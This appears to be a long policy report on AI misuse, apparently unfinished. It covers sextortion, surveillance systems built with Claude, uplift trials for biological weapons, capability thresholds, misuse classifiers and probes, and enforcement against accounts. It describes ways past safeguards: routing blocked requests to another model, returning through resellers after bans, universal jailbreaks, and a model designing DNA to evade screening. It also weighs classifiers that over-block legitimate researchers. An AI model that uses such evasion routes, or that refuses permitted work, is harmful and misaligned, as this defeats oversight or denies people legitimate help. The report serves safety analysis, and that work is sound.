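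NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day of sexual extortion for money in 2025, 37% more than the year before. Many of the victims were teenage boys, and NCMEC knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who killed themselves after such extortion. In Britain, boys account for 95% of the sexual extortion reports to Report Remove, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. These totals include extortion without AI, so they do not show how much of the rise AI caused.

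An EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. EU legislators were still negotiating criminal laws on such material in March, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). British law makes it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce such images or to pass that model on. Authorities can probably enforce these rules more easily against a company that sells an app than against someone running a downloaded model at home.

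### A surveillance system for Mali

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used one Claude subscription to do most of the engineering on a national surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic found that the system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and phone calls. It can also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

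Intelligence officers using Lakana 360 can enter any phone number and have a language model write a dossier on its owner. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some surveillance records, but at the consultant's request the dossier tool does not require one. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented cases of Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic does not report whether Lakana 360 contributed to any of these cases.

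Claude helped build Lakana 360 but did not run it. When Anthropic closed the consultant's account, Claude's help with further development ended, but the system stayed in use because it runs on local computers with a local model.

### Tracking critics abroad

Anthropic also banned a group of accounts that it linked to Chinese police and state security bodies. One local security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and on human rights organisations. It asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests to be scouting ahead of an operation, but does not report what happened at the events. The bureau also wrote up its method as a manual for using AI.

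Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a police academy student, but the student later obtained guidance that named ten private citizens in China for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. In another of the linked operations, Claude complied over many sessions.

The bureau may well have been acting legally under Chinese law, but Anthropic's rules prohibit surveillance and profiling without consent. The legality of the Malian case is less clear, because the consultant designed the system to get around a legal restriction. In both cases Anthropic could enforce its terms without deciding whether anyone had committed a crime. It would make little sense to report a user to the local police if the user works for them.

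### Which of these uses need a frontier model

Sexual abuse imagery depends less on frontier developers than fraud or surveillance does. Experts and officials told NBC News that offenders use open-source models and ready-made platforms. Some also try mainstream services, but if a company blocks them, they can run an image model privately. Frontier models may matter more for the websites that distribute the images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that coding agents could help offenders build and maintain these sites, but it has not measured whether they do.

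Fraud varies more in how much it depends on strong commercial models. The dating-app studio used Claude for long conversations, a small model for short replies and another model for pictures. Cheaper models could probably have handled much of the flirtation as well. The North Korean operatives had a better reason to use a strong commercial model in 2025, because they needed code that an employer would accept every working day. Downloadable models have improved since then and can probably now do much of that work.

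In surveillance, a strong model seems most useful for building the system. Building Lakana 360 took sustained engineering, but a local model was enough to write its dossiers. Cheap models can probably also handle routine summaries of news and social media posts.

Covert work with people may be more demanding. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic spent several days using Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It declined some of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation.

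## How much AI helps people develop biological, chemical and other weapons

Unlike a romance scam, which consists mostly of text that a model can write, a weapon also takes materials, equipment and people who know how to handle them. A model may therefore answer questions about weapons very well and still be little use to someone trying to make one. Most tests so far concern biology, and far fewer concern chemical weapons. The evidence on conventional weapons comes mainly from cases that Anthropic found among its own users.

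### What a test has to show

To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same work without the model. That group must have the other resources a real person would use, such as search engines, textbooks and videos. Otherwise the researchers will credit the model with successes that people would have had without it. The tasks also have to resemble the real work, which can take weeks and depends partly on manual skill.

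A model's test results meet neither condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 out of 1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions with images. Experts averaged 0.221. The model clearly knows a lot of virology, but the test doesn't measure whether a beginner would ask it the right questions, notice a wrong answer or keep a dish of cells alive.

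Developers have seldom published trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found such a trial only at Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The trial had a proper comparison group, but it did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

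### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared how novices performed in a real laboratory with and without AI. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models before learning which group they were in.

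Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task. They also had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Together they stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tested how accurately participants could measure small volumes and RNA.

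Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The result rules out a very large effect for these people and models, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

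The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

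After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

How participants used the models helps explain the figures. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

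The trial was easier than a real attempt in one important way, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. But it may understate the danger, since the participants were beginners at both biology and using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a seat on the board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design.

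### Computer tasks and expert users

When the whole task takes place on a computer, AI helps novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on written questions and coding problems in biology. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two groups scored about the same only on a set of long virology tasks (0.53 with AI and 0.58 without).

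These results are consistent with the laboratory trial. A beginner can copy a model's correct answer into a form, but still has to carry out a laboratory procedure themselves, even if the model describes it correctly. Someone who looked only at the computer tasks would probably overestimate how much the same model helps in the laboratory.

Anthropic has relied heavily on experts to assess its 2026 models. Specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer.

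Anthropic also ran a harmless exercise that called for similar skills. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

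That is decent evidence that a model can make up for some missing expertise on paper, but weaker evidence of uplift, because no team worked without the model. Anthropic instead asked the participants, and seven of nine said the task would have been impossible without it. Participants can be wrong about this. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more confident in its value, while those using it became less confident.

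*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model released in November 2026, quotes Anthropic's results from two further exercises. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, and poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

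Mythos 5.1 had a related weakness. Its plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles, and it corrected itself only when someone objected. Experts tended to catch its mistakes, but people who did not know enough to object carried them into the next step. A novice therefore gets less from the same model than an expert does.

### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers use such tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two of these thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would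 otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1. The company says it assumes this to be cautious, as it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold. In November, it judged that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to CB-1 is its High level. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied this level to the model's reasoning version. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, as OpenAI's *GPT-5* acknowledges. It has since treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*.

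OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. GPT-6 Astra, which reached Critical in cybersecurity, was the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any field (OpenAI, 2026).

Thresholds matter because they trigger safeguards. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, while vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Developers also have to keep the promised safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites Anthropic's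 disclosure that its biology classifiers did not cover some contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

The CB-2 decisions are harder to defend than the CB-1 ones because they involve judging that a model is not dangerous enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Mythos 5, fell below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could still significantly help well-resourced attackers.

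Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now depends on whether a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet, and Anthropic's view of Mythos 5 would have been less consistent with the old wording.

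*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's case rests mostly on exercises with people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and few expert-level ideas. Relying on these exercises is probably better than relying on exams that models already pass, but they are slow and small, and the results depend on how well a few participants use the model.

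Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. Each model does a little better than the last, and each small step looks acceptable. The models' remaining weaknesses might then disappear suddenly, perhaps because a user finds a way to work around them. He doubts current tests would reveal this in advance.

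*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra levels between CB-1 and CB-2, each based on how much a model reduces a particular obstacle to making a weapon. Anthropic already adds safeguards to models that it places below CB-2, so stated levels would make those decisions easier to check. The extra levels would help little with a sudden jump in a model's capabilities, because a company would have to detect the jump with the same tests.

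### Biological research on Anthropic's platform

Anthropic's threat investigators have a different kind of evidence, the requests that scientists made to Claude. All five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involve working researchers who got around its ban on using Claude from their regions.

In one case, virologists wanted help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system better. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Claude's biology classifier blocked the requests. The operator of the virologists' covert platform responded by sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

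Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, a project that was at an early stage. Because of the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models, this person ended up using two of its weakest, and Anthropic judged that the help they gave was limited and mainly clerical.

Safeguards did much less in the other three cases. A researcher using Claude Opus 5 through a reseller had it draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins for state-supported programmes, with largely medical aims. One of them asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the materials vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let nearly all of the venom and toxin work through by design, because the company built it to keep known catastrophic weapons away from novices.

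None of the cases resulted in a weapon. Anthropic takes them as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work, not that an attack is close. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is stronger than Anthropic's interpretation. In three of the five cases, most of the work went unblocked until Anthropic closed the accounts.

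The five cases were also unusual. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

It is hard to say how much AI helped these researchers. Preparing a grant application in an hour may have saved the applicant weeks, but whether any experiment happened sooner depends on how long the funding, approvals and laboratory work would have taken anyway.

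### Conventional weapons

Anthropic also described six cases of military work, which the table summarises.

| Actor | Aim | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and longer-range missiles | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| A user probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and sales proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages and some of the software |
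| Russian freelancers | A swarm of attack drones that could choose their own targets | Ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| A Chinese military researcher | Software for choosing which air defences to attack or jam | Built 12 versions and switched the default targets to Taiwan |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Goods with civilian and military uses, bought in ways that avoid European export controls | Sought quotes and managed orders, one of which the manager described as already shipped |
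| A Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Information about a foreign microwave weapon and its suppliers | Produced briefings for senior officials |

Anthropic did not name the Yemeni group, but The New York Times reports that the context points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement.

The Yemeni case is the clearest example of AI replacing skilled labour. The group used Claude in place of software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had deployed a working weapon.

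According to Anthropic, the actors in all four weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude saved them programming and paperwork, so these cases provide little evidence about whether AI could help someone without that hardware or knowledge. Some had also prepared to work without Claude. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that run offline, and the Chinese military researcher had connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network.

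Anthropic also tests its models on simulated targeting and weapons engineering, and has found that they are steadily improving. Like virology exams, these simulations leave out many of the difficulties of real-world work. An engineer can correct a simulated flight in minutes, but a failed launch destroys the rocket and may leave little evidence of what went wrong.

### Practical skill or capable actors

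People who think AI adds little to the danger of biological weapons usually point to the need for materials and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The laboratory trial is good evidence for their view. Beginners who had the best models available at the time, a full laboratory and two months to practise mostly failed, and they found videos more useful than any model.

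In the trial, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends so much on practical skill. Tacit knowledge may therefore be a weaker barrier than specialists think, at least for some steps.

Others reply that the concern should be state programmes rather than beginners. A state programme already has laboratories, trained staff and, in the bird flu case, probably the virus itself. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A modern equivalent could use AI heavily without anyone mentioning a weapon in a request.

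This side also stresses how quickly models are improving. The models in the laboratory trial dated from mid-2025, and Anthropic's newer models save experts more time. But biologists who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no better than the older one, and some rated it lower.

The Soviet Union built its programme without AI, so a capable team's use of a model doesn't show that the team needs it. How much a model helps such a team depends on which part of the work holds it back. Current models already help with reading, planning and data analysis, but the expert exercises suggest that they still help rather little when the limit is the judgement of a few outstanding scientists.

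The two sides are largely talking about different people, novices and experts, and both may be right. The evidence that novices gain only modestly comes from a controlled trial, but the trial tested models that are now well over a year old. The evidence that experts gain more is recent but is based on ratings and estimates. A trial in which experts worked with and without a current model would do more to settle the disagreement than another exam.

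### Controls outside AI

Some obstacles to developing weapons do not depend on what an AI model will answer. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA, and suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it is especially useful against people whose activity frontier developers cannot monitor.

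AI could also weaken DNA screening. Anthropic has tested whether a model can design DNA that would pass screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all of the test's criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic concluded that its models can get past some screening checks, but not reliably. It has little faith in the scoring, which can reject designs that would work and accept others that would not, and it plans to drop the test. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well screening would stop someone using AI.

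Screening DNA orders protects only against people who need to buy from a supplier that checks. It would do little to stop a laboratory that already holds samples of a virus, so it is a better defence against novices than against state programmes.

Export controls cover some of what screening misses, including certain toxins and the parts for missiles and drones. The Moscow procurement manager's case shows how AI can help people evade these controls. Claude looked for intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, drafted emails that hid the real buyer and wrote briefings that openly described the plan to avoid European rules. The briefings were unusually incriminating, as most of the other requests were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic found these requests particularly hard to detect because each one looked like ordinary office work.

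## Detecting misuse and deciding what to do about an account

Many harmful requests, like the Moscow procurement manager's, look innocent on their own. Developers therefore check for misuse at several points. They train the model to refuse, run automated checks on what it reads and writes, and look at how an account behaves over time. Automated checks can cover nearly every conversation. Human investigators can read only a tiny share, but they can take much more into account.

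### Trained refusal

Developers train models to decline requests that break their rules. This training costs very little to run and works even if the developer keeps no record of the conversation. But users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) consider current training methods too fragile to rely on alone.

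Refusals are getting harder to bypass. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built the tests from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse most dual-use cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

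### Classifiers and probes

A developer can check every conversation for misuse with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Having a second large model read every conversation would be much more expensive, and might double the cost of running the service.

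*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a probe and a larger classifier to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores each answer as Claude writes it, smoothing the score over neighbouring words so that one alarming word does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the larger classifier evaluates the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores.

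The researchers ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that ran a large classifier on everything.

Google's system for detecting cyber misuse applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a Gemini model. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

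OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then uses a reasoning model to check whether an answer breaks its rules. In higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer partway through for a separate check of whether it is harmful.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. The numbers in this example are invented.

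Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would find 99 of the 100, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

The developer then runs a second classifier on the flagged conversations. It catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

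| | Malicious conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After the second stage | about 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

The second stage removes 99% of the false alarms but also drops five malicious conversations. If an investigator spends ten minutes on each flag, review time falls from nearly 1,700 hours to about 32.

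This calculation assumes that the second classifier is no more likely to wrongly flag an innocent conversation when the first has already done so. In practice, both might well flag a virologist's legitimate question about a dangerous virus. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent conversations that reached it, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 5% of flags would be correct.

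A second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so a probe and a text classifier might still flag the same innocent virologists.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the developer responds to a flag. A developer may accept many mistakes if a flag only blocks one answer. But if each flag closed an account, the two-stage system in the example would ban about as many innocent users as malicious ones.

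### Published error rates

Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests now use much less compute and interfere less with harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to compute use and led Claude to refuse 0.38% more harmless requests. The new system adds about 1% to compute use and flagged 0.05% of traffic. Because that figure includes any real attacks, the rate of wrongful flags is at most 0.05%.

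Average error rates hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation system wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a fairly easy chemistry test but 26.05% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. A developer could still report a very low overall error rate while blocking a professional chemist several times a day.

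When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately had its cyber classifiers block some requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", which the company made much larger than in any earlier release.

Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the total disruption, not a false-positive rate. The rate for academic questions may have been far higher. In a small test by seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions. The test covered one configuration at one time, and Anthropic has since changed the safeguards. Its next model, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, though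 Anthropic still expected its safeguards to trigger more often than those on the less capable Opus 5.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the wide margin. He argues that if Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 with strict safeguards, users would have had the older Opus model all the time, instead of only in the roughly 5% of cases where a block sends them back to it. This is a good argument for most customers, but it is much weaker for a biologist whose work falls mainly within that 5%.

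Misses are harder to measure because a developer does not know what misuse it has failed to notice, so companies use test sets to estimate them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitor caught 94.8% of the harmful biology examples in a deliberately difficult set, but only 80.6% of the cyber examples. One likely reason for the difference, offered by Kramár and colleagues, is that attackers' requests closely resemble common defensive ones.

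Missing a fifth of difficult cyber examples may matter less than it seems, since OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 80.6% chance of being caught, fewer than 1 in 100 attackers would get through three undetected. The chances are not independent, though, because a jailbreak that works once may work again. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

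An outside test shows the trade-off between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes the test's set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the questions that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

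### From flagged conversations to an account

Developers can learn little about a person from one flagged conversation, so they also add up signals over time. In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues used a risk score that combines results from Anthropic's classifiers with public and internal threat intelligence.

An account can score highly even if its user means no harm. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. Anthropic would want to know about this so it could improve its safeguards, even if it had no reason to punish the user.

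Investigators can then look for related accounts, which might share a payment card, use the same network address or work on the same unusual project. None of these links is conclusive. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and a reseller's account may carry requests from people who have never met. Relying on several independent links is safer than relying on one.

Customers that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. This works only if the customer supplies the identifiers and keeps them consistent.

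At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. An investigator can ask questions that a classifier reading one exchange cannot answer, such as whether the user's story matches the targets and whether there is a victim. For example, the messages from the Chinese dating apps did not reveal the fraud on their own.

### Refusing, limiting, watching or banning

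Refusing is usually the right response to a single doubtful request because it prevents the immediate harm without requiring the developer to decide whether the user is a criminal. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model. This helps honest users carry on, but it also lets attackers learn what the safeguards will stop.

Limiting an account is appropriate when its pattern of use is worrying but could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may apply stricter blocking, remove access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ask the user to apply for vetted access. A security consultant, for example, can then keep using the model for most work while proving who they are.

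A developer may also keep watching an account instead of banning it immediately. A banned actor knows they have been noticed, and may move to a new account or another company's model before investigators have found the rest of the operation. Watching for another few days might reveal other accounts, the tools the group is building or victims who need a warning.

If a developer leaves an account open to watch it, the actor can keep using the tool to do harm. When someone is extorting hospitals, another day of observation could mean another victim, so the developer should stop the harmful work at once. Watching is easier to justify if the actor is still planning, or if safeguards can block the dangerous parts. There is also less reason to watch when the developer already has good records, because investigators can study those without allowing more activity.

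Bans are appropriate when the evidence of serious misuse is strong. They stop all further help through the account and force the actor to spend time and money replacing it. But OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders do similar work. A ban can also seriously harm someone who has built a business on the model.

### Recurring failures

Attackers may divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent, as the Chinese state group GTG-1002 did. The pattern appears only when someone looks across sessions, accounts or products. For example, an account might ask for a harmless-looking network tool on Monday and help sorting another company's passwords on Thursday. OpenAI has responded by having its monitors consider more context for high-risk users, and Anthropic is developing ways to detect long chains of automated actions. Neither approach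 can detect the parts of a project done on a competitor's model.

A user may falsely claim to have permission to attack a system, as real security testers do, and the model cannot check with the system's owner. Investigators may notice signs that the claim is false, such as a supposed client that is in fact several unrelated companies, or a request for a ransom note. Developers can also verify users separately, so that the model doesn't have to judge the claim from the conversation. OpenAI continues to monitor verified users, because someone may steal a trusted account or use it for unapproved work.

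Sometimes a model refuses a request but helps when the user tries again. Developers can look for repeated attempts after a refusal, have outsiders attack the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers on what they find. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one reported, but the institute expected to find more. Four private companies later tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is encouraging, but such jailbreaks may still exist.

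Fixing a jailbreak can cause safeguards to block more legitimate requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags routine programming more often. The benefit of blocking the technique was probably small, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

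**Returning users.** A banned user may open another account, buy access through a reseller or steal a customer's key. They may then resume the same project, sometimes within days, as happened with the covert platform for virologists. Developers can compare new accounts with closed ones, ask for stronger proof of identity before granting sensitive access, cancel stolen keys and warn the keys' owners. These measures don't keep a determined actor out permanently, but each return takes effort and gives investigators another chance to learn about the operation.

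Safeguards can block security and biology researchers, who ask about dangerous things because their work is to prevent or understand them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra will stop some defenders from fixing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Developers can find these errors by measuring them separately for specialists and by investigating complaints. They can then train better classifiers, offer a weaker model for the blocked request or give verified researchers more access. Otherwise, researchers may move to a model with fewer safeguards and no monitoring.

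### Appealing a mistaken decision

A mistaken block may delay a user by a few minutes, but someone who has lost an account needs a way to appeal. The appeal should go to a person who did not make the original decision and who will consider outside evidence, such as a security tester's contract with the company whose network they were examining.

A developer can't easily give a flagged user a full explanation. An honest chemist would like to know exactly which sentence caused the flag, but an attacker could use that information to avoid being flagged again. The developer can at least name the rule it thinks the user broke and say what evidence might change its decision.

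The developer may also have deleted the conversation or never kept it. For example, OpenAI has a separate monitor that stops AI agents from exceeding their instructions, but because of its privacy commitments, OpenAI cannot always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation.

The share of appeals that succeed is a useful but imperfect measure of mistakes, because some innocent users will leave without appealing and some guilty users will appeal with a convincing story.

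### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets. A company that stores these conversations could leak them, let its staff read them out of curiosity or pass them to the police. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that governments might now be able to see what is collected through safety monitoring.

The base-rate example strengthens this objection. The developer scans 10 million conversations to find 100 malicious ones, and even after two stages of screening, slightly more than half of the conversations that reach an investigator belong to innocent people.

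Developers reply that they can limit who sees the data and for how long. Contrast Security reports that Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. It also reports that Anthropic logs any staff access to the data and does not train models on it. Better detection also protects privacy, because people review fewer innocent conversations.

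Developers have good reason to keep records for a short time so they can recognise harmful work split across several requests, but this does not justify keeping everything indefinitely or letting staff search it freely. Customers also have to trust what the developer tells them about who looked at their data, and independent audits of the access logs would make that easier.

A developer that keeps records only briefly will miss some things. The Chinese hacker who attacked Vietnamese organisations used Claude for nine months. If a developer deleted its records after 30 days and nothing had raised an alarm earlier, its investigators would see only the last month of a campaign like that.

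## Deciding who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities

A developer can avoid some hard decisions about dual-use requests through vetted access, which means giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has already checked.

### Between full release and none

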